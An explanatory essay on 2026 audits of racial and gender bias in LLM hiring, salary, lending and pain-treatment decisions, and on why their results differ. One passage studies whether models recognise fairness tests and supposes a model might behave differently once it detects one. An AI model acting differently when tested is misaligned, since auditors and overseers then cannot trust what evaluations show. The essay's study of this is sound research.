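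This is partly because some cues change much more than the user's apparent race. Dialect, for example, also changes the question's grammar and reading level. OLMo 2 never predicted that users who wrote in African American English were Black, but its answers showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may have been responding to the language rather than to any inference about the writer.

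An explicit label avoids most of these side effects, but few real job applications state the applicant's race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each one separately, which seems better than averaging gaps with opposite signs.

### Four audits from 2026

**Callbacks.** In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) stayed closest to the original résumé experiments. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in name, one Black-sounding and the other White-sounding. They asked 14 models, one profile at a time, whether to call the applicant back.

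Only pairs in which the two profiles got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the profile with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

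Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias, but they didn't test this, and results from one model are little evidence about 2023 models in general. Their confidence intervals account for variation in which postings were sampled, but not in which names were used.

The average gap is also a poor measure of how often a name matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. About 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 favoured the White-sounding one, so the average gap was only 3 percentage points.

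Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They combined 40 pairs of first and last names with 12 profiles for each of three tasks (hiring, lending and medical triage). The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications.

The audit included 36 planned comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts, three domains and three formats. About two would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance alone, so the analysis corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction, including the 0.047-point higher rating for job applicants with Black-sounding names.

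A test that finds nothing may be too weak, so they also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to check whether the analysis would detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. After adding 12,000 more ranked applications to the hiring data, they could rule out a penalty for Black-sounding names larger than 0.052 positions in a list of four. The estimates for lending and triage were less precise.

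**Salaries.** For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous résumés in November and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them old or small, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

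But the male versions also had words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic". The researchers therefore swapped these descriptions between the sexes for 300 of the résumés. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
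| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the description accounts for the whole gap. An auditor who tested only the combined versions would have wrongly concluded that the model favoured male names.

**Pain treatment.** Young and Matthews, also in November, asked 17 models, some at more than one setting (24 configurations in all), to assess patients' pain and decide whether to offer opioids. The cases were the same for patients of four races and two sexes, indicated by either a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study.

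They also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated the same prompt. This is a useful baseline because models that choose words at random sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. Changing the patient's identity typically changed the answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did. The results for opioids were less precise than those for pain ratings, so moderate differences in treatment remain possible.

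### Why audits disagree

One difference between these studies is the cue they use. A model might learn in training to be careful when a prompt states someone's race, but react differently to a name. In the pain study, six differences remained statistically significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration. All six involved explicit labels and meant higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. This fits the idea, but in one of those cases the name produced a difference of almost the same size that wasn't statistically significant.

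The prompt matters too. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B on callback decisions and found a gap of 1.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same model on callback decisions and found no detectable gap when they pooled it with four others. The two audits used different instructions, names and applications, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference.

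Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed the job advert and kept the candidates the same. They gave six small models profiles with explicit racial labels. Adverts with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" produced much lower scores for non-White candidates. A model could therefore pass an audit that uses one advert and fail one that uses another.

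The format of the question can itself affect an audit's results. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it. However, they allowed ties, and the reversal may partly come from forcing models to rank identical applications. They also found that the first application in a list gained 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured, so an auditor should rotate the order.

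Models may also **recognise that they are being tested**. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier ranking requests and asked what the requests were for, first as a multiple-choice question and then as an open one.

| The four applications | Ranked all four equally | Called it a fairness test (list) | Called it a fairness test (open question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
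| Identical, except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, with names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The result in the first row may simply mean that models rank otherwise identical applications equally, since they did the same when only a hobby differed. It may not show that they hide a preference when they detect a test. The last two rows show that the list of answers suggested the idea of a fairness test, since few models mentioned one when asked the open question.

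If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the audit measures the cue's effect during tests, which may differ from its effect in normal use. Giving the four applications different qualities seems to hide the audit's purpose well, but it makes the estimate less precise. The first 150 disguised sets of job applicants gave an interval from −0.15 to 0.20 positions, too wide to rule out the penalty from the charity benchmark.

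### Which applicants the average describes

The effect of a name can depend on the rest of the application. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the callback gap was 4.1 percentage points for the stronger résumés and 2.3 for the weaker ones. The overall gap was 3.2 points because they sent roughly equal numbers of each. If 80 percent of the résumés had been weaker, the expected gap would have been 2.7 points.

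The measured effect of a name depends especially on the choice of applications when the model makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers every score by 2 points and a model shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. The name changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score at least 70 but less than 72. If 5 percent of applicants are in that range, the name lowers the shortlisting rate by 5 percentage points, but an auditor who writes only excellent applications would find no difference.

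Similar problems can occur with other outputs. In a pilot for the pain study, the cases stated how patients rated their own pain, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Changing a patient's race could not affect those models' answers, so the researchers removed the ratings from the main tests.

Editing a name also breaks its links with the rest of the application, the problem that motivated *PopResume*. A real applicant's college or volunteer work may already suggest her race. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers the score by 4 points on applications without such clues, but by 1 point on applications that mention a historically Black college. An audit that uses only the first kind would find an effect of 4 points. If half of real Black applicants mention such a college and the rest give no such clues, the average effect of their names is 2.5 points. An auditor who has tested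 both kinds can correct this by weighting each result by how common that kind is among real Black applicants.

A paired audit holds qualifications fixed, so no weighting can recover the part of a gap that comes from real differences in them. A lender's model that penalises broken work histories could pass every name test and still give Black applicants much lower scores. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports a similar limit for edits to protected fields. Correcting the decisions that those fields had changed narrowed the gap in selection rates but did not close it, because features that count as merit were correlated with the protected attributes.

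An auditor who overwrites an input, such as a name, needs no causal graph, no overlap and no records of anyone's race. For studying how a model treats a name, a paired audit seems clearly better than adjusting historical data.

She can also avoid much of the loss by starting from a random sample of the lender's real applications and replacing only the names. The average then describes the lender's applicants, and the other features keep their real relationships to one another. Some applications will still contain clues to race that contradict the new name, and she can report the effect separately for those.
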